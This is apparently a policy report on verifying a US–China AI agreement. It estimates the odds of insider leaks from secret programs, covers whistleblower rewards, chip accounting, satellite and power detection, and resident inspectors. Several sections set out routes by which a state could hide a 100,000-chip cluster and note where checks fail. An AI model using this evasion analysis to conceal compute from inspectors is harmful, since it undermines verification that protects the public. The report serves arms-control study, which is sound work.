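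The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The American public learned of the project only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Soviet leaders kept the secret because they wanted to copy the bomb. A government that learned of a rival's secret AI cluster might also prefer to steal the model trained there without exposing the cluster.

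South Africa built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in March 1993, before any insider had given the public a full account. Other governments had been suspicious since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert.

The numbers of people in the table are approximate, and most include workers who did not know what they were helping to build.

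| Program | People | Years before an insider revealed it | What the insider revealed | What others already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Over 60,000 | 14 | The program's size and civilian cover | Suspicion since the 1979 anthrax leak |
| Soviet nerve agents | No reliable figure | About 20 | A new class of nerve agent | The public knew of older agents |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Several thousand | About 9 | The calutron plants | Suspicion of a bomb program |
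| Iraqi biological weapons | Probably hundreds | About 10 | Fuller details, which prompted Iraq to admit it had filled weapons | Suspicious imports, and Iraq's partial admission |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona | Nearly 30 | Photographs and the likely size of the arsenal | US intelligence knew of the weapons |
| Manhattan Project | 130,000 at its peak | About 2 | The bomb's design, but only to the Soviet Union | Soviet spies in Britain had reported on bomb research |
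| South African nuclear weapons | About 1,000 | None did before the government's disclosure, after almost 20 years | Not applicable | Suspicion since 1977 |

Pasechnik, Alibek, Kamel and Vanunu disclosed what they knew abroad. Mirzayanov spoke out at home and went to jail, although by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had a fairly free press. An insider would find it much harder to do either in a state that controls both its borders and its newspapers.

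Alibek's superiors had told him that the United States was secretly making biological weapons too. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no such program, which helped turn him against the work. The staff of a secret AI project would probably hear a similar justification, and those who believed it would be more likely to keep quiet.

### Grimes's formula for the chance of a leak

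Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly a secret gets out. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. As in the earlier example with six participants, the chances that each one keeps quiet multiply, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

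Grimes estimated *p* from three American cases, assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The National Security Agency had 30,000 employees, and Edward Snowden revealed its internet surveillance after about six years, which gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20 in a million. The FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, which a scientist in its laboratory exposed, gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure, to be generous to the people keeping the secret.

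With *p* at 4.09 in a million, the chance of a leak each year is about 2% for a project of 5,000 people and about 18% for one of 50,000. For longer periods, Grimes treats the yearly figure as a steady rate φ, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−φ*t*</sup>. Over ten years, the chance is 18% for 5,000 people and 84% for 50,000.

The original paper contained a mathematical error. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when the group shrank over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations for shrinking groups in *Correction*. The error did not affect groups of constant size, so the figures above are unchanged.

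Another reader in the same discussion objected that three cases can't give a general value of *p* when the value from one is more than 50 times as high as the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. The objection is right about precision, since at the FBI rate a project of 5,000 people would have a 71% chance of a leak each year instead of 2%.

All three cases were also US government programs, whose staff could go to reporters or members of Congress without risking execution. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, since its doctors published results in medical journals for decades. Grimes's sample also leaves out any secrets that insiders have kept, which probably makes *p* too high. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks other choices more than make up for it, such as counting every National Security Agency employee as knowing about the surveillance.

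The Soviet biological weapons program offers a rough check from a more repressive state. Applying Grimes's method to 60,000 people over 14 years gives a *p* of about 0.85 in a million, one-fifth of Grimes's figure. If the program averaged 30,000 people, *p* doubles to 1.7 in a million. This is only one case, and the program eventually became public, so the true rate for a tightly controlled state could be lower.

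The table gives the chance of at least one leak in a year at three values of *p*.

| People who know | Soviet rate (0.85 in a million) | Grimes's rate (4.09 in a million) | FBI rate (245 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 71% |
| 50,000 | 4% | 18% | Almost 100% |

The chance that someone will inform on a state program depends more on how many people know it violates the agreement than on how many work on it. A government can keep that knowledge to fewer people by telling each team only what it needs to know for its own work, as the Manhattan Project did.

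### How China holds on to its AI researchers

China has made it harder for AI experts to leave the country. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended the limits to some start-up founders and company heads, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. It is unclear whether this rule covers the families of all restricted staff.

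Beijing's main worry seems to be that American companies will hire these people or buy their firms. Officials became more concerned after Meta bought the Chinese AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal they later forced Meta to undo, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. But the limits would also stop a potential informant from defecting, as Pasechnik did in France. An engineer who got out alone would leave any family behind within the government's reach.

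China's wider rules on leaving the country took effect on September 15. They let officials block the exit of anyone suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Officials need not tell people about a ban if doing so could harm national security or an investigation, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). Someone planning to defect might therefore discover the ban only at the airport. The Chinese government says the rules don't restrict normal travel, as Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) reports. That is probably true for most travelers, but it may not be true for the few who know state secrets.

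China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, also requires people who work with classified information to get permission before going abroad, and it continues to limit their travel and employment for a period after they leave the job. Giving state secrets to a foreign organization usually carries five to ten years in prison, with life imprisonment or death for the gravest cases. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security publicized the death sentence of a former research engineer who had sold secrets to foreign spies.

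### False names in the Shenzhen lithography project

China's secret project in Shenzhen to build an EUV lithography machine shows that a major technology program can leak even when the state goes to great lengths to hide it. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the project gave recruits from ASML identity cards with false names. One veteran engineer recognized former colleagues inside and had to call them by their aliases. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the recruits were building or that they were there.

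Huawei helps coordinate the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across the country. Its semiconductor staff often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week, and teams with more sensitive tasks have limited access to phones. Managers keep the teams apart, so few people know the scope of the work.

At least two people with knowledge of the project talked to foreign reporters at Reuters, even though the project was strictly secret and its staff had reason to fear prison.

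But Reuters published its story in December 2025, six years after the government began the lithography project and many months after engineers had finished the prototype. A similar delay would give a hidden AI cluster enough time to complete several training runs. The lithography project also depended on people who had worked for years at a Dutch company, and some of them presumably still had contacts abroad. A government could staff an AI cluster with people who had never worked outside China.

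### Proposals to protect and pay informants

Scher and colleagues list whistleblowers among the ways to find undeclared chips and to check that nobody is doing banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts whistleblowers first among eight measures against covert projects. It recommends secure and anonymous channels, strong incentives, and possibly asylum for informants and their families. One model is the US securities regulator's reward program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

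These measures are meant to change what the philosopher Charles Pigden calls the "defectibility" of a conspiracy. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that a conspiracy is defectible when its members would lose little and gain much by leaving. Money does not seem to have been the main motive for Pasechnik, Alibek or Mirzayanov, which fits the view that an engineer would value asylum more than a cash reward.

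A reward program for AI informants would also need its own funding. Nobody can reliably collect a fine from China or the United States, so the parties would have to set up a fund in advance. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the chips for a 10,000-chip cluster would cost roughly $310 million. At the securities regulator's rate of 10% to 30%, a reward based on that cost would be $31 million to $94 million.

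*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Under Grimes's formula, a 10% annual chance of a leak among 5,000 people requires *p*, each person's chance of leaking in a year, to be about 21 in a million, which is 25 times the Soviet rate. Among 500 people, *p* would have to be about 210 in a million, close to the rate at the FBI laboratory. Asylum and a large reward might make informing much more attractive, but there is no good evidence that they could raise *p* to 250 times the Soviet rate.

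### Would governments accept a reward for treason?

Many governments would see such a program as an attempt to buy treason, because joining the agreement would mean inviting an international body, partly staffed by their rivals, to pay their own scientists for secrets. An engineer who contacted the body about an illegal cluster might also know about missiles or codes, and a foreign intelligence officer working there could ask about those too. China and the United States already treat disclosing defense secrets to foreigners as a serious crime.

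Rewards can also attract liars. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used it in 2003 to help justify invading Iraq. A false report about a secret AI cluster could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, proposed one way to protect informants from the charge of treason. He wanted every country, under a treaty banning nuclear weapons, to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Informing would then be lawful at home, and every government would face the same risk of being reported. An AI agreement could limit this right to a few facts, such as where a cluster is and how many chips it has, and pay informants only after inspectors had confirmed those facts.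 That would discourage fabrication and keep other military secrets protected.

Even this narrow version would be hard to negotiate, and a government planning to cheat could sign it and still punish informants for some other offense. Offers of asylum are more realistic because they do not need the other side's consent. Britain, for example, accepted Pasechnik without asking Moscow. But an informant protected by a rival's intelligence service is easy to dismiss as a paid agent, so the informant's documents and photographs would matter more than their testimony.

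### When AI does the research

A secret AI project may need far fewer people than a weapons program. DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its technical report on V3, a leading model when the company released it in December 2024. If 200 people knew about a forbidden training run, the chance of a leak would be less than 0.1% a year at Grimes's rate.

AI could reduce the number further. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that in October its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

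These figures measure work, not jobs, and a company may use the extra capacity to do more research instead of cutting staff. But suppose a state project with 5,000 people cut its staff in proportion to the work AI did. If AI did 26% of the work, the project would need 3,700 people, and the yearly chance of a leak at Grimes's rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%. If AI did 90%, the project would need 500 people, and the chance would be 0.2%. With 50 people, it would be about 0.02%.

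The value of *p* would probably fall too. A government that needs thousands of researchers has to hire many it does not fully trust, but one that needs only 50 can choose the most loyal, pay them well and watch each one closely. AI agents could also monitor the staff's messages and movements for signs that someone was about to talk.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. It notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A large hidden cluster would still need builders, guards and electricians, but most of them would know only that they were working on a secret building that used a lot of power.

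## Checking a state when no participant can be expected to report

Inspectors who cannot count on an informant have to find the chips, the building or the electricity use themselves. A government that controls everyone working on a secret cluster can still leave physical evidence, because it has to obtain the chips and release the heat they produce.

### A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents

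Suppose China's leaders decide to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the size at which the example agreement requires a declaration. In about seven hours, the cluster could reach the limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's Ascend chips will average about 0.59 H100-equivalents each in 2026, so the cluster would need about 170,000 of them, or 11% of that year's output. It would draw about 100 megawatts at the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, or about 210 megawatts at the rate of Huawei's Horinger site.

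The table shows who would have to help and whether any of them counts as an independent party under the scoring test. The 2028 column applies if Chinese plans for memory and lithography roughly succeed.

| Link | Who would take part | Independent in 2026 | Independent in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Huawei and SMIC | None | None |
| Tools and materials | SMIC's suppliers | ASML, JSR and other foreign companies | Fewer, but probably still the photoresist makers |
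| Memory | CXMT, or foreign memory already in China | Samsung and SK Hynix, but only as past suppliers | None needed for new chips |
| Building | Huawei or a state telecom company | None | None |
| Electricity | A state grid or generating company | None | None |
| Skilled staff | A state institute, perhaps with engineers from a private lab | None | None |

The foreign companies would not learn where Huawei sent the finished chips, so even in 2026 nobody in the table is both independent and likely to know about the cluster. By 2028 Huawei could get the memory from CXMT alone, because the cluster would need only about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce with Chinese HBM that year.

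A hidden cluster might also be harder to spot by then. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a planned network that would run on 80% Chinese chips and could be ready in 2028 if Chinese factories can make enough chips. Inspectors would then have to distinguish an illegal data center from many more large, legitimate ones.

### How nuclear inspectors list the routes to a bomb

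The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has to check governments whose own nuclear staff are unlikely to inform on them. It uses a method called acquisition path analysis. Analysts list every technically plausible way a state could get material for a bomb, given the plants and skills it already has. They do not judge whether the state intends to use any of them.

The IAEA (2014) gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and secretly extract plutonium from them. Inspectors therefore need a way to detect each of the four steps. They can measure material at the plant and check how the operators use the reactor, but they have to search for the workshop and the extraction site.

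Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, describe how IAEA teams do this. The teams gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear industry, draw the possible routes, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long each route would take.

The time estimates help determine how often inspectors need to visit. The IAEA's glossary lists 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium that might be enough for a bomb. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel. Under the traditional rules, inspectors therefore aim to detect a theft of unirradiated plutonium within a month and a theft of used fuel within three months.

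Each step also gets a target, such as a required chance of detecting it within a set period. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that calculates the minimum number and thoroughness of inspections needed to meet these targets.

The IAEA does not apply the full method to China or the United States. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) explains that the five states recognized as nuclear powers by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which facilities to offer for inspection. The IAEA selects some of these facilities and analyzes only how material could leave them. Both governments would therefore have to accept much more under an AI agreement than they have under nuclear safeguards.

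### The routes to a hidden AI cluster

The same method works for AI chips if 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which a cluster must be declared, replaces the 8 kilograms of plutonium. The table applies the method to the larger cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | What inspectors could detect | Time needed | Independent party likely to know |
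|---|---|---|---|
| Leave existing chips undeclared | Gaps in the first declaration, an undeclared building | Months, mainly to prepare the building | None, though foreign chipmakers have old sales records |
| Divert new chips | Chips missing between the fab and the data center, an undeclared building | About five months, if the cluster got a quarter of Huawei's output | None |
| Misuse a declared cluster | Forbidden work on known chips | Hours | None, unless outsiders use or monitor the site |
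| Build a secret fab | Construction, missing tools, orders for parts and chemicals | Years | Foreign toolmakers and their service engineers |
| Rent chips abroad | Unusually large orders for computing power | Weeks | The foreign cloud company |

A government could in theory link up ordinary phones and computers instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly.

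Building a secret fab is the slowest route and the one most likely to involve an independent party who understands what is happening. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such fabs to remain infeasible in the coming years. They add that even if simpler fabs became useful to a cheater, these would still be easier to find than the clusters they supplied.

The other routes need very different inspection schedules. Counting chips every month or two could reveal a diversion while it was still going on. But Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could exceed Scher and colleagues' training limit in about nine hours, so inspectors would have to monitor declared clusters continuously.

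### Counting chips from the fab to the data center

Inspectors can treat a country's chips like money in a bank account. At the end of a year:

missing chips = chips at the start + chips made or imported − chips destroyed or exported − chips found at the end

Suppose China declares 2.5 million chips, makes 1.5 million more and shows inspectors 50,000 broken ones. It should have 3.95 million left. If inspectors can find only 3.78 million, 170,000 are missing, enough for the hidden cluster. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation, but theirs never balances exactly because some material sticks to pipes and measurements have errors, whereas chips can be counted one by one.

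Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose they have a complete list of the 1.5 million new chips, with a serial number and location for each, and 170,000 are not at their listed locations. Each randomly chosen chip has an 11% chance of being missing. The chance of finding at least one missing chip in *n* checks is 1 − 0.89<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches about 90% after 20 checks. If the government had hidden 17,000 chips, enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would need about 200 checks for the same chance.

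This calculation assumes that the serial numbers are hard to fake and that the list includes every chip. If SMIC never recorded 170,000 of the chips it made, checking the recorded ones would not reveal the others. Someone therefore has to count chips as SMIC makes them.

The best place to count is where SMIC tests the finished dies. An inspector there would see how many passed, a number SMIC's foreign suppliers can only guess. A second inspector could count chips at the packaging plant, where workers join the dies to their memory, and a third could compare that count with the amount of memory CXMT had delivered.

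Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and halting production at any fab where inspectors could not do this. They consider this technically sufficient today because so few factories make advanced chips. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part when the government itself is suspected of cheating.

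Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China differ by enough chips to fill 13 clusters of 100,000 each. Even a perfect count of new chips would not reveal old ones that China left out of its first declaration. This problem should shrink over time because AI chips wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, and a hidden cluster would need replacements.

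*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. It rates hardware inventories low on feasibility because no existing international body could demand them. The parties would have to create one, and would probably have to promise to keep the inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

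### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could start work at declared data centers almost immediately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* says they could use existing technology to count the chips, examine them for tampering, check the site's security and install cameras.

Future chips might also help confirm their own location by replying to a signal from a server, which measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of the server sending the signal, the chip must be within 200 kilometers. Several servers can narrow the area further. MIRI warns that current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced government from faking the reply, so for now this method cannot replace a physical count.

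Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A large training run requires chips to exchange a lot of data, so inspectors could monitor network traffic and power use for signs of one. They could also rerun a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the operator switch off the chips, then check that the chips stayed off.

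The equipment should be affordable. According to Rodriguez and Cox, supporters of a US–China deal estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

Inspectors also need a procedure for when the numbers don't match. The IAEA first asks the state for an explanation, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It can then request more information, repeat its measurements or ask for a special inspection with wider access than usual.

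Measurements can expose a false declaration without an informant, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples from North Korea's nuclear complex and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites in February 1993. Despite the evidence, North Korea refused to let the inspectors in, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

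### Finding undeclared sites

Most of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner, but inspectors cannot locate a chip just by knowing who owns it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI, which looked only for large data centers, has identified sites holding only about 15% of the total. In the worked example, Huawei would own the 170,000 hidden chips, so researchers could already have counted all of them among the chips with a known owner.

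Of the 4.5 million chips without a specific owner, about 1.1 million are in a general category for China. The hidden cluster would need only about 15% of that number.

Satellite images are better for finding large data centers than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose program looked for data centers in satellite images. It found every one in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chillers, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container.

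The cluster of 100,000 is far above the size at which detection becomes doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site this big would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out concealment. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies have better images and may do better.

Power data would be of limited use. A 100-megawatt cluster would not show up in national statistics because it would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.01% of China's electricity. Because the government controls the grid companies, foreign inspectors would need their own meters, or the right to visit any site with a large, steady load and no obvious explanation. Many of these sites would be smelters, chemical plants and ordinary data centers.

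Public records are another source of evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities bought some of the chips, and others passed through Southeast Asia. Such research works well for goods that cross borders, but an Ascend chip that goes from a Chinese packaging plant to a Chinese data center leaves no customs record.

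The IAEA already uses software to gather news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. The software labels them by country and facility and passes them to analysts to check. Krawec rates a similar system for monitoring AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent.

Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If three checks each have a 50% chance of finding the cluster, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 88%. But if all three rely on records from the same ministry, a single decision to falsify those records could defeat them all. Sources of evidence, like informants, therefore need to be independent. A satellite image, an inspector's count and a Japanese supplier's sales records are much stronger evidence together than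 three Chinese government databases.

### Interviews with staff

A data center needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment sellers, among others. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors interview some of these people to spot-check what their government has reported.

Interviews can be useful even if nobody intends to reveal anything. An inspector can ask a technician how many cooling units arrived last month and compare the answer with the delivery records. The inspector can also ask to meet an AI researcher who has stopped publishing and find out what that person works on now.

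But employees may not feel free to talk. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had agreed to the inspectors' conditions. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no active program to build the weapons the inspectors were looking for, so the scientists' refusals had been poor evidence that their government was hiding one.

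Choosing interviewees at random would at least protect them from suspicion, because an employee who met inspectors would not have volunteered. Suppose 200 people know about the cluster, and inspectors interview 100 people chosen at random from a list of 20,000 that includes all 200. The inspectors have about a 63% chance of meeting at least one person who knows. That person might still say nothing, so interviews are better for checking other evidence than for finding a cluster.

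### How much computing power could China hide?

In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that proposes delaying superintelligent AI until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It recommends a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centers that each side could inspect.

The group also estimated that if China competently diverted chips, starting a year in advance, it could keep 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% confidence range, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan well.

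If each of today's 20.2 million chips counts as one H100, that range is about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, which includes the example cluster of 100,000. In the scenario, the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million, so the group's estimate implies that China could probably hide that cluster by then.

This is broadly consistent with the conclusion of Koopmanschap and Barten. But neither study tested its methods against a government that was really trying to hide a cluster. The AI Futures Project's figure is also for diversion that leaves no *unambiguous* evidence. Ambiguous evidence could still justify an inspection if the agreement gave inspectors the right to demand one.

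The plan's supporters think a small hidden project is tolerable because computing power largely determines how fast AI research advances. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of the plan's text, so his account is sympathetic.

Critics doubt that the hidden project would stay so far behind. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that researchers may discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A small cluster would then be as dangerous as a large one is now. Another reader replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. The plan also tries to slow research on algorithms. But if both governments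 learned of such a method, each could use it secretly on clusters too small for inspectors to find.

Other critics think the group worries too much. They expect that spies would find a covert project and that leaders who fear AI enough to sign a deal wouldn't want to run one. But a government can fear uncontrolled AI and still want a slightly better system than its rival has.

The disagreement about algorithms matters more than the exact percentage. If computing power remains decisive, an agreement can survive a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents for years, but otherwise even very good chip counts will not be enough to sustain it.

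### Adding independent parties by agreement

Governments could also use the agreement to supply the missing informant, by requiring each state to let outsiders work inside its supply chain. An inspector who lived near SMIC's fab, worked for an international body and had diplomatic immunity would be independent of Beijing, would know how many chips the fab made, and could safely tell that body.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at each site. They monitored the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not move freely inside the factories.

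Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to work where employees test and package the chips, rather than only watch the gate. Astral Codex Ten describes a version in which the United States and China both send auditors to the chip factories. Chinese inspectors would need access to American plants, and probably to TSMC's in Taiwan. Access to the Taiwanese plants would raise the question of whether Beijing was inspecting a foreign company or claiming authority over the island.

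China would have good reason to fear that inspectors would pass on more than a chip count. Someone who knew how many of SMIC's dies failed, and at which step, could tell Washington which tool to restrict next. TSMC would similarly worry that Chinese inspectors would copy its methods. The parties could reduce the risk by hiring staff from other countries, pointing cameras only at finished chips and reporting only totals. That would protect most manufacturing secrets, though a military might want to hide the total number of chips too. A government that refused to reveal that total could not credibly join an agreement based on counting chips.

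Sovereignty is a harder objection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA's most intrusive inspections depend on an additional agreement that states can decline, so the most worrying states can avoid them. An AI agreement could make resident inspectors a condition of joining but could not force any state to join. The missile treaty is a more encouraging precedent, because two rival powers accepted inspectors on their soil in return for the same access.

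Outside servicing would be less intrusive, since ASML's engineers already work in Chinese fabs. The agreement could require the original manufacturers to service all advanced lithography machines and report any that had disappeared or been moved. Most of these engineers are local employees, so the companies would have to send foreign staff protected by the agreement. Outside servicing would help expose a secret fab, but not the cluster in the worked example.

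It would also conflict with the policies of both governments. Congress is considering the MATCH Act's limits on servicing, but the US government would have to accept that foreign engineers were keeping Chinese fabs running. China would have to keep relying on companies it is trying to replace.

A government can always expel inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002, but other governments would immediately know that something had changed. If the government then began diverting a quarter of Huawei's new chips, other governments would have about five months to respond before it had enough for the cluster, or about nine hours if it used Horinger instead.
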